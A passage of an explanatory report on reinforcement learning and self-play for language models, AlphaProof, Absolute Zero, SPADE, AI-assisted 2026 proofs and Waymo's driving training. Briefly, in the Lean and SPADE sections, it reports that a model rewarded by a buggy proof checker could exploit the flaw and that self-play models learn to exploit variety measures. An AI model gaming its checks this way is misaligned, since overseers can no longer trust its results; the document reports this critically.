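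Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since an AIME answer is just a number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. For most of these problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid steps. They also found that distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems the small model could solve.

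However, the experiment in the table used few problems. At 128 problems a step, 450 steps go through the training set about 29 times. Over the last 300 steps, the model's score on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its score on new problems barely changed. Some of the narrowing may have come from training on the same problems too often.

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, supports the opposite view. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) points out that these gains came on tasks the base model did badly, specifically some two-dimensional letter puzzles. Yue and colleagues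 had mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics and programming, where a base model sometimes succeeds.

### What the 2026 experiments found

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in the same models. They trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. They most often saw the result Yue and colleagues had described, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that one base model rarely solved, training raised that model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% in a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

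This doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy. If training raises the chance of success on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, even if the model uses a method it already had. Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that one model used on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each before and after training. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. After training, 12.7% of the model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at that question, though some of those methods might have appeared in a larger sample.

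To rule this out, researchers need to know exactly what a model learned in pre-training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which rules replace one string of letters with another. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens, so the model needed shortcuts.

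Even with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one move. It found many such combinations and reused them on later problems.

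Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This worked well at first and then levelled off, because the model copied the invalid steps in those attempts along with the valid ones. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that appear more often in wrong answers. Reinforcement learning produced similar shortcuts in an ordinary language model with four billion parameters, which learned to simplify logical circuits. Some of these shortcuts worked on a type of problem that had not required them in training.

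This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add a procedure that the base model practically never used. But the base model had already learned every rule, and the hard problems were hard mainly because of the limit on length. Reinforcement learning combined steps the model had already learned into new methods. When Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pre-training, the emergence of shortcuts depended on how well the model had learned to chain the basic steps together.

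A few outside solutions can also help when a model can't find one on its own. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. In a second version, the researchers looked for problems at the edge of each model's ability, showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share solved was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Much like AlphaStar's human matches, the teacher's solutions showed the model an approach that it could then practise.

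### Why reliability matters

Even if reinforcement learning added no new methods, reliability would still matter a lot. A user who asks for legal advice can't do much with 256 answers, only one of which is right. On a long task, even a small chance of error at each step adds up. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish more than a third of the time. The model would have gone from almost never completing the task to completing it often, but someone who tested only the individual steps might say it had gained no new ability.

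Yue and colleagues' result is a more serious problem for tasks that human text barely covers. If the base model never succeeds at such a task, ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce, so the developer has to provide demonstrations, easier versions of the task or rewards for partial progress.

Transfer to other tasks is also unpredictable. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, and on many other kinds of task one model improved while the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems, one model improved at programming but not at everything else. A developer can't assume that enough practice at mathematics will produce a generally better reasoner.

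### How much can a model learn from pass or fail?

A further objection to this kind of training is its cost. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals one bit when p is 50%. At a success rate of 1%, it is only 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and another failure provides little information. A success provides 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts. On average, the model needs about 12 attempts to get one bit. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that takes more than 120,000 tokens.

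Pre-training provides feedback on every token. If the average token gives the model two bits of information, a text of 10,000 tokens provides 20,000 bits. That is about 250,000 times as much as one reinforcement learning attempt of the same length provides at a 1% success rate.

GRPO can waste even the little information available. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Cai and colleagues identify this as a reason ordinary reinforcement learning makes so little progress on the hardest problems. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%.

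For long tasks this can be expensive. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that one long attempt at a difficult software task costs between $0.10 and $1 in computation. At a success rate of 1%, the first success would cost $10 to $100 on average, and a model needs many successes on many tasks. If the task takes days instead of hours, or requires a laboratory, each attempt costs far more and still yields at most one bit of information.

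The bits are not equally useful, however, because much of the information in text concerns spelling, names and phrasing, while a reward measures whether the model did what the developer wanted. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were correct, or less than 0.7 megabytes. That is too little to teach a model mathematics from scratch, but it was enough to raise R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, presumably because the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

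Developers can also choose problems that provide more information. A problem that the model solves half the time provides about 12 times as much information per attempt as one it solves 1% of the time, and practice can raise the model's success rate on a problem from 1% to half. Khatri and colleagues got better final results by ignoring groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, and by dropping problems once the model succeeded on at least 90% of attempts. DeepMind selected tasks in XLand for the same purpose. The cost argument is therefore strongest for long tasks on which success is rare and no one can supply easier versions.

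### What more computing power buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of computing on advanced AI chips to measure how results improve with the amount of reinforcement learning. They held the model and the training problems fixed, and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had set aside. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

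Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, M is 5,000 chip-hours and B is 2. It reaches 40% after 5,000 hours, 52% after 10,000 and 57.6% after 20,000. Doubling the training again, to 40,000 hours, takes it only to 59.4%.

The curves predicted the results of longer training well. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and the second half followed it closely. But the ceiling could change. In one set of experiments, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model beat the smaller one's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. So a training run that has levelled off may need a better method or base model, and hasn't necessarily reached a limit of reinforcement learning in general.

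In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord made a more pessimistic estimate from graphs that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. He calculated that developers would need roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as letting a model think for 100 times as long, and about a million times as much to match the step from one generation of GPT models to the next.

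Ord argued that the early gains had added little to total training compute only because reinforcement learning started from such a low level. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, for example, used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ten times as much would have raised the total for both stages by only about a third. Another tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by about three and a half, and a third tenfold increase by about eight. Developers were already scaling up in this way in 2025, when OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as it had on o1.

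Ord was probably right that this source of cheap progress would run out. The larger figures are less certain, because they extend a trend from one family of models far beyond the measured range. Cheng and colleagues found that even within a single training run, the reliability of such forecasts varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. Ord's estimate also covers only the return on reinforcement learning itself, whereas Khatri and colleagues found with a larger model that spending on the base model can make later reinforcement learning more effective.

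### Have the pessimistic estimates held up?

Leading developers still combine pre-training with reinforcement learning in 2026, but they publish little about how much compute they use for each, so Ord's estimate is hard to test directly. A fair test would apply very different amounts of reinforcement learning to copies of one base model and measure the results on a wide range of work.

The best models have improved at least as fast in 2026 as in the previous two years, which is evidence against using Ord's estimate to predict an early end to rapid progress. It is weaker evidence against the estimate itself, because developers were also improving their base models, algorithms and training tasks, and running models for longer on each problem. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that steady progress in AI usually comes from many separate advances, with new ones replacing those that stop producing gains.

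These methods are still limited by the supply of suitable tasks, because they all need a reliable way to tell success from failure. DeepSeek could check the final answer to a mathematics problem but could not reliably check a written proof, so it left proofs out of R1-Zero's training.

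## AlphaProof and Absolute Zero: problems a machine can set and check for itself

A computer can reliably check a mathematical proof written as code. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, a small core program called the kernel checks every logical step. Each proof passes or fails, so Lean can score attempts at mathematics much as the rules of Go determined whether AlphaZero had won or lost. Ordinary programming is nearly as easy to check, since a computer can test code by running it. Outside games, mathematics and programming are the subjects where practice is easiest to score.

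The essay *Self-Play By Analogy* explains why scoring matters. People left alone with a simple game should all learn to play it well, because bad strategies lose. But a group left alone with a language develops a dialect, and groups that discuss an issue only among themselves tend to become more extreme in their original views. The essay predicts that a language model learning from its own talk would drift in the same way, and that its initial mistakes would grow, because nothing marks success or failure. In mathematics, a proof checker prevents this drift.

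Even an exact checker is software and can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a flaw in Lean, since fixed, made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. A model rewarded for passing a faulty checker could learn to exploit the fault instead of learning mathematics.

### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

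DeepMind's AlphaProof treats a proof as a single-player game. The position consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A move is a "tactic", a short command that advances the proof.

A good tactic for proving that some prime number is larger than n is to introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers up to n. AlphaProof then has to show that p is larger than n. This is true because every number from 2 to n divides n! exactly, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.

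AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. A proof whose first tactic leaves parts of three and five steps therefore scores −6, while one whose first tactic leaves two parts of four steps scores −5, although both proofs have nine steps in all. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

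A neural network with three billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search like AlphaZero's then tries the suggestions in Lean. In Go, AlphaZero can consider every legal move, but a tactic can be almost any line of text, so AlphaProof samples a few and then samples more in positions that the search visits often. When a goal has several parts, the search favours the one that looks hardest, since the proof fails if any part can't be proved.

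### Eighty million problems from one million

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and self-play produces all the later positions. Mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove. Lean provided what Schaul calls feedback by checking the proofs, but it did not provide what he calls coverage, a broad enough range of problems to learn from.

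People had written millions of problems in ordinary language but far fewer in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model as a translator, starting with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. DeepMind then trained it further on problems with known correct translations. A small version of AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the correct one, and the translator learned from those that passed. It eventually turned about one million problems into 80 million formal statements, many per problem.

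Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 typical problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, the translator succeeded 60% of the time on its first attempt. But a wrong translation is still a mathematical statement, so AlphaProof can practise on it. If the translator leaves the word "positive" out of a problem about positive numbers, for example, the result may be false, and AlphaProof can practise by disproving it. The training system therefore had AlphaProof try to prove some statements and disprove others, at random. It more often selected statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed longer searches after failures. AlphaProof learned only from the proofs and disproofs it found.

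This practice took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Making the problems by translation took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

Human material entered at every stage:

| Stage | What people supplied | What the machine produced |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | – |
| Imitation | 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics | – |
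| Translation | About 1 million problems and 2,500 expert translations | About 80 million formal statements |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% of the training examples, again from Mathlib | The other 90%, from its own proofs and disproofs |

AlphaProof is therefore much closer to the first AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. Its results also suggest that the supply of problems mattered. The translator correctly translated 81% of the Olympiad algebra problems but only 33% of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof's best results on past Olympiad problems were 73% in algebra and 20% in combinatorics. We would expect this pattern if AlphaProof was weakest where it had the fewest good practice problems, though combinatorics may simply be harder to handle in Lean.

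### Practising for a single problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train specifically for it. Guided by 791 examples, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trains on both the variants and the original. Human mathematicians do something similar when they solve an easier version of a problem first.

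AlphaProof solved 33% of past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with two minutes on one chip per problem. Twelve hours of search raised this to 44%. Training on variants of each problem, for an average of 500 chip-days, raised it to 58% by producing proofs that search alone had not found.

DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of special training for each, but failed to solve the two combinatorics problems. One of the three it solved was the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants had solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and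 the combined score of 28 out of 42 was at the silver-medal level, one point short of gold.

### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own exercises

Unlike AlphaProof, which varied problems that people had supplied, Absolute Zero Reasoner, introduced by Zhao and colleagues in 2025, uses no collection of human problems. One language model invents small programming exercises and also solves them. Each exercise has a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out the missing one. If the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, the model may have to predict that output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from a few examples. The computer runs the code to check the answer.

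The model earns a reward for solving exercises and another for setting useful ones. If s is the share of attempts at an exercise that succeed, the reward for setting it is:

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

An exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, and one that it solves in six gets 0.25. The formula rules out trivial and impossible exercises and, among the rest, rewards harder ones more. As the model improves, its old exercises stop earning rewards, so it has to invent harder ones. The model thus generates questions of the right difficulty itself, whereas DeepSeek had to provide them for R1-Zero's training.

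The best-known version of Absolute Zero started from a seven-billion-parameter model pre-trained largely on code. Its average score on programming and mathematics tests rose by 10.2 percentage points. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although the self-play training used only coding tasks. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion, and the three-billion-parameter model levelled off while the larger ones were still improving.

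As with R1-Zero, the "Zero" in the name does not cover the base model's pre-training on human text and code. The transfer to mathematics probably depended on that pre-training, because a system with no prior exposure to algebra cannot learn it from a few thousand exercises about short programs. Larger models gained more, which fits this explanation, although size could also have helped in other ways.

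### Why such loops level off

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points to a basic difficulty with this arrangement. A model that sets its own problems has the same knowledge when setting them as when solving them, so it struggles to pose any that go beyond that knowledge, and it may reinforce its own errors. Three projects from 2025 dealt with these difficulties in different ways.

R-Zero uses two copies of a base model, one to set mathematics questions and one to answer them. The setter's reward is highest when the solver's answers are about evenly divided. No program checks the answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. If six attempts out of ten give 12 and four give 15, training favours 12 even if the right answer is 15. Over three rounds, a model with four billion parameters gained about six points in mathematics and slightly more in general reasoning. But the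 share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%, because the questions had become harder. The feedback was getting worse even as the scores rose, much as *Self-Play By Analogy* had predicted.

SPIRAL avoids unreliable answers by having language models play games whose rules determine the winner, such as noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. Practice at poker alone raised a base model's average scores in mathematics and general reasoning by about eight points. This is more transfer than AlphaZero showed, most likely because the player was a language model that could put its reasoning into words. A model that played against a fixed opponent stopped improving once it had learned to beat that opponent, whereas self-play kept the matches close. But the variety of tasks is still limited to the games the researchers chose.

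In SPICE, the setter reads a document and writes a question about it, using the document as the source of the correct answer. The solver has to answer without seeing the document. Models gained about nine points in both mathematics and general reasoning. SPICE's supply of new questions lasts longer because the documents come from a large collection of human writing.

The experiments mostly began with base models, whose output often rambles or lacks a final answer. Part of these gains may therefore come from learning to lay out an answer properly, which almost any training with a reward could teach. SPADE offers a better test because its largest experiment began with a model already trained to follow instructions.

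### SPADE: a model that writes its own environments

SPADE's model writes a complete small environment as a computer program, with a starting situation, rules for what each action does, and a reward, and then practises in it over several turns. Because the environments are ordinary code, the model is not limited to a fixed set of parts, unlike POET and XLand.

The model also writes a hint for each environment, and part of its reward for designing the environment is the difference that the hint makes:

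reward = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one environment, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. The difference is close to zero if the model already does well without the hint, or if the environment is impossible even with it. A large difference means that the task is solvable but the model has not yet learned how to solve it. Liu and colleagues combined this difference with a bonus for environments in which the model succeeded 40% to 60% of the time.

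They also gave the designer passages from 15,000 documents on mathematics and science, and a memory of earlier environments that had proved useful. Then they removed these parts to see which mattered. The main model had 30 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles:

| Version | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
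| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without the documents | 53.5 |
| Without the memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Without the memory or any training of the designer | 40.5 |

Without the documents, the designer repeated itself, at one point producing the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. By Liu and colleagues' measure of variety, 100 of its environments amounted to about four distinct ones, compared with 68 for the full system. The versions without documents or memory peaked after about 110 of the 400 training steps and then declined, while the version with GPT-5.5's environments peaked after about 175.

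Varied environments were not enough either. The version that scored 40.5 had the documents and produced environments as varied as the full system's, but training in them left the model worse than when it started. Its designer never learned which environments suited the solver. The documents determined what the environments were about, while the memory and the designer's training kept them at a useful difficulty.

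The most direct study of collapse from 2026 is Ivison's, as summarised by Liu and colleagues. It found that a model that invents programs without outside material ends up producing a handful of nearly identical ones. Rewarding variety fails because the model learns to exploit any measure of variety it trains against. Giving the model outside documents worked longest. Bailey and colleagues tried another remedy in a theorem-proving project that, like outside documents, adds something the training loop cannot alter. They had a separate, fixed model score the proposed theorems.

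The full version of SPADE was still at its strongest late in training. This is encouraging because it shows that the usual decline can be postponed, but the decline may still come later. The run lasted only 400 steps, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer cannot write environments more complex than its base model can express.

A model can widen its practice considerably by writing its own environments, but it still improves most on tasks like those it practised. The average gain was 13 points on the four sets of puzzles, which most resemble the training environments, and about three on the four tests of competition mathematics, science and programming. Scores on the two mathematics tests rose by only 1.3 and 0.9 points. When Liu and colleagues had the model design environments for using software tools instead, scores again rose most on the tests most like those environments.

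### The problems that AI solved in 2026

The training method for these experiments is public, but the measured gains on tests were modest. The most impressive mathematics of 2026 came from systems whose training is largely secret.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it.

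Twelve days later, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space. A rotation of ordinary space moves most points but keeps its axis in place. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space (a separable complex Hilbert space) must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude found an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the paper is five pages long. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three separate checkers.

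OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released hundreds of further results in October. It said most of these came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Few people expected such speed; the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

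OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the company's October results to an "internal frontier model", and *Go Check Yourself* credits the invariant subspace result to an internal Claude research model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how it trained these systems, so there is no evidence that self-play produced the results. The systems may have trained on millions of theorems they generated themselves, on problems that people wrote, or on both.

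More is known about how people used them. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it repeatedly, according to press coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). By his own account, retold in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A specialist cited by Torres judges that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Schaul had imagined a closed system reaching the Riemann hypothesis by setting its own targets, but this proof relied on an expert and a great deal of human mathematics.

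Claude can do some of what Schaul described, however. In August, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. People occasionally commented on priorities, but according to Anthropic they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them. But they were working towards a known result. It is not known whether Anthropic also trains its models this way.

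These achievements do count against Silver's view that human data leads to a dead end, at least in mathematics. Claude, a language model trained on human text, helped prove something that no human had proved. Whether the human text was necessary is still an open question.

It is also unclear how far such ability extends. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. An agent can attempt a proof thousands of times, which it cannot do with a couple's wedding.

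## Self-driving cars and robots: practice in the physical world

Driving should suit reinforcement learning better than planning a wedding does, because a car has few controls, it makes the same kinds of turn thousands of times, and a crash is easy to recognise. Yet driving took far longer to automate than Go. In 2009 Google began the project that became its sister company Waymo, and in May 2024 Waymo was still providing only 50,000 paid rides a week, according to the journalist Claire Yubin Oh.

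### Why AlphaZero's method did not work on the road

A car on a real road gains an hour of experience per hour, whereas AlphaZero played more than a thousand games of chess a second. The car also can't learn to avoid pedestrians by trial and error, because it would injure or kill many people in the process.

The reward for driving is hard to define. If a developer penalises only crashes, the best policy is to stay parked, much as POET's walkers stopped in front of obstacles. If the developer also penalises delay, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable to save a minute, and whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a delivery van. Developers therefore need people to judge a lot of driving.

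Ordinary traffic is plentiful, but the situations that determine whether a car is safe are rare. About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a self-driving car had the same death rate, r, its chance of covering m miles without a death would be:

e^(−rm)

Cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need roughly that many miles without a death to be fairly confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated this in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Strictly speaking, the company would have to restart the count whenever it changed the software.

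A simulator can provide the miles of driving, but, like Genie 3, it is limited by the data used to build it. Brakes and tyres are fairly easy to simulate, but a cyclist wobbling with a bag of shopping is harder, and developers have to model such behaviour from recorded traffic.

Self-play works very well for driving in a simulator. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), researchers at Apple filled simulated streets with copies of one driving program, which practised for 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles) without any human driving data. The trained program beat the best earlier systems on three tests and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. But the simulator gave it the exact positions of nearby cars, so it never had to interpret a camera image, and it never drove on a real road. Practising with copies of itself could teach it to merge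 and give way, but not what a police officer's raised hand means.

### The gap between simulation and reality

An agent trained in a simulator usually does worse in the real world, and researchers call the difference the simulation-to-reality gap. Real motors respond late, surfaces grip unevenly, and cameras get dirty.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings from one attempt to the next. The developer trains the agent with many different values for friction, weight, size, delay and lighting, rather than trying to get each one exactly right. An agent that can cope with all these variations is more likely to cope with the real world, because the real world may resemble another variation of the simulator.

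OpenAI tested this on a robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another without dropping it, and a trial ended after 50 successes. An agent trained without randomisation typically managed none on the real hand. With randomisation, the median was 13. The same agent typically reached the limit of 50 in simulation, so much of the gap between simulation and reality remained. Randomisation also increased the simulated practice the agent needed from about three years to about 100, which OpenAI ran in about 50 hours.

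Domain randomisation handles only the differences that somebody thought to vary. A program can vary friction by changing a number, but no single number controls the odd things people do near a school when classes end. The method is therefore more useful for a robot's grip than for a car's judgement of other road users.

### The soufflé argument

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders observe that many skills take people years or decades to learn through sequential feedback. A cook learning to make soufflés, for example, has to taste one before improving the next. Faster chips might shorten the thinking between attempts, but not the baking. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 40% chance that anyone would find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans by 2043.

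The time that such training takes is roughly:

number of rounds that must follow one another × length of each round

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts in each, which gives some idea of how many rounds current methods use. If each step had meant baking 512 soufflés at once for 40 minutes, training would have taken about 289 days, which is slow but hardly a barrier to AGI. If each step had been a twelve-week swimming course, training would have taken about 2,400 years.

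So the argument is weak for short tasks and potentially very strong for long ones. Even on long tasks, useful feedback often arrives early. A swimming teacher can see within minutes whether an instruction has helped, and can try a different one without waiting for the course to end.

A fleet of cars or robots can learn more from each round of practice than a single machine can, because each member can try a different change, and the fleet can pool the results and start the next round from the best one. The fleet may need far fewer rounds, but each round still takes as long as the physical task. A simulator can shorten the round itself, provided that simulated objects behave as real ones do.

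Transfer is the most promising approach for tasks that are both slow and hard to simulate, because it reduces the number of practice rounds needed. An experienced pastry chef who has never made a soufflé may need only a few attempts. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours partly because they already know what children, ice and ambulances are.

The argument also depends on what counts as AGI. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work but couldn't cook or drive might count under a looser definition, but not under Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, which includes physical jobs. Still, some intellectual work has slow feedback too. A manager may not know for a year whether a reorganisation was a good idea.

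In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driving as a model for other work in which mistakes can do serious harm. A company can't put an unsafe car on every street, but it needs experience on real streets to make the car safe. So it starts small, collects data, improves the car, expands a little and repeats the process. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as gradually through other work of this kind, however quickly it masters games.

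Waymo's first fifteen years fit this description well, but its weekly rides then rose from 50,000 to 500,000 in less than two years. A company that expands cautiously at first may be able to expand much faster later, so the slow start of a technology like this is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

### How Waymo trains its cars

Waymo's published research combines human data with reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), its researchers trained a simulated driver on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. Imitation worked well in ordinary situations, which the recordings covered. Adding reinforcement learning, with simple penalties for hitting things and leaving the road, cut failures in the hardest situations by 38%.

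In December 2025, Waymo described a broader system in which one large model underlies the driver, a simulator and a critic. The critic searches driving records for poor decisions. Waymo then generates better responses to the same situations, trains the driver on them and tests the new version in simulation before releasing it. In February 2026, the company added a world model built on Genie 3 that produces camera images and laser-sensor readings. It can simulate situations the fleet is unlikely to meet often enough to practise on, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

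Waymo has driven billions of miles in simulation and hundreds of millions of driverless miles on real roads. Engineers still need real driving to learn which situations to simulate, because they are more likely to overlook a slightly unusual arrangement of traffic cones than something as strange as an elephant on the road.

### What 270 million miles taught, and what they did not

By November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 vehicles, served 15 cities and drove about six million miles a week, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. At that rate, the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would take 46 weeks instead of twelve and a half years.

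Waymo compared its record with that of human drivers over 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury. The cars could already drive themselves when they covered those miles, so the total, which the company equates to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, overstates the practice they needed to learn. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, after about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a safety driver on board. That distance is a better estimate of the physical practice it needed to get started, though it is still more than twenty lifetimes of driving.

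The later miles have been useful mainly for finding rare failures. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes at least eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. The fleet drives six million miles a week, so this happened about once every four million miles. The fleet covers that distance, which is more than four lifetimes of driving for one person, in five days.

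Waymo took longer to correct the failure than to find it. It updated its software on 6 November, and within days three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. California's regulator barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The resulting recall covered the whole fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo also released an update in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations that federal investigators are examining happened after that update.

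This partly supports the soufflé argument. Engineers can use thousands of cars to look for mistakes at the same time, but they have to release each correction and watch what happens before they know whether they need another. However, each round takes only days or weeks, and a successful correction reaches every car at once.

The cars also still get some human help. In California in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff assisted a car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Collisions of any severity fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data. A driverless service can therefore be much safer than human drivers before it can handle every situation alone, as long as it can recognise when to ask for help. An AI system in an office could also start out by doing what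 it can and asking people for help with the rest.

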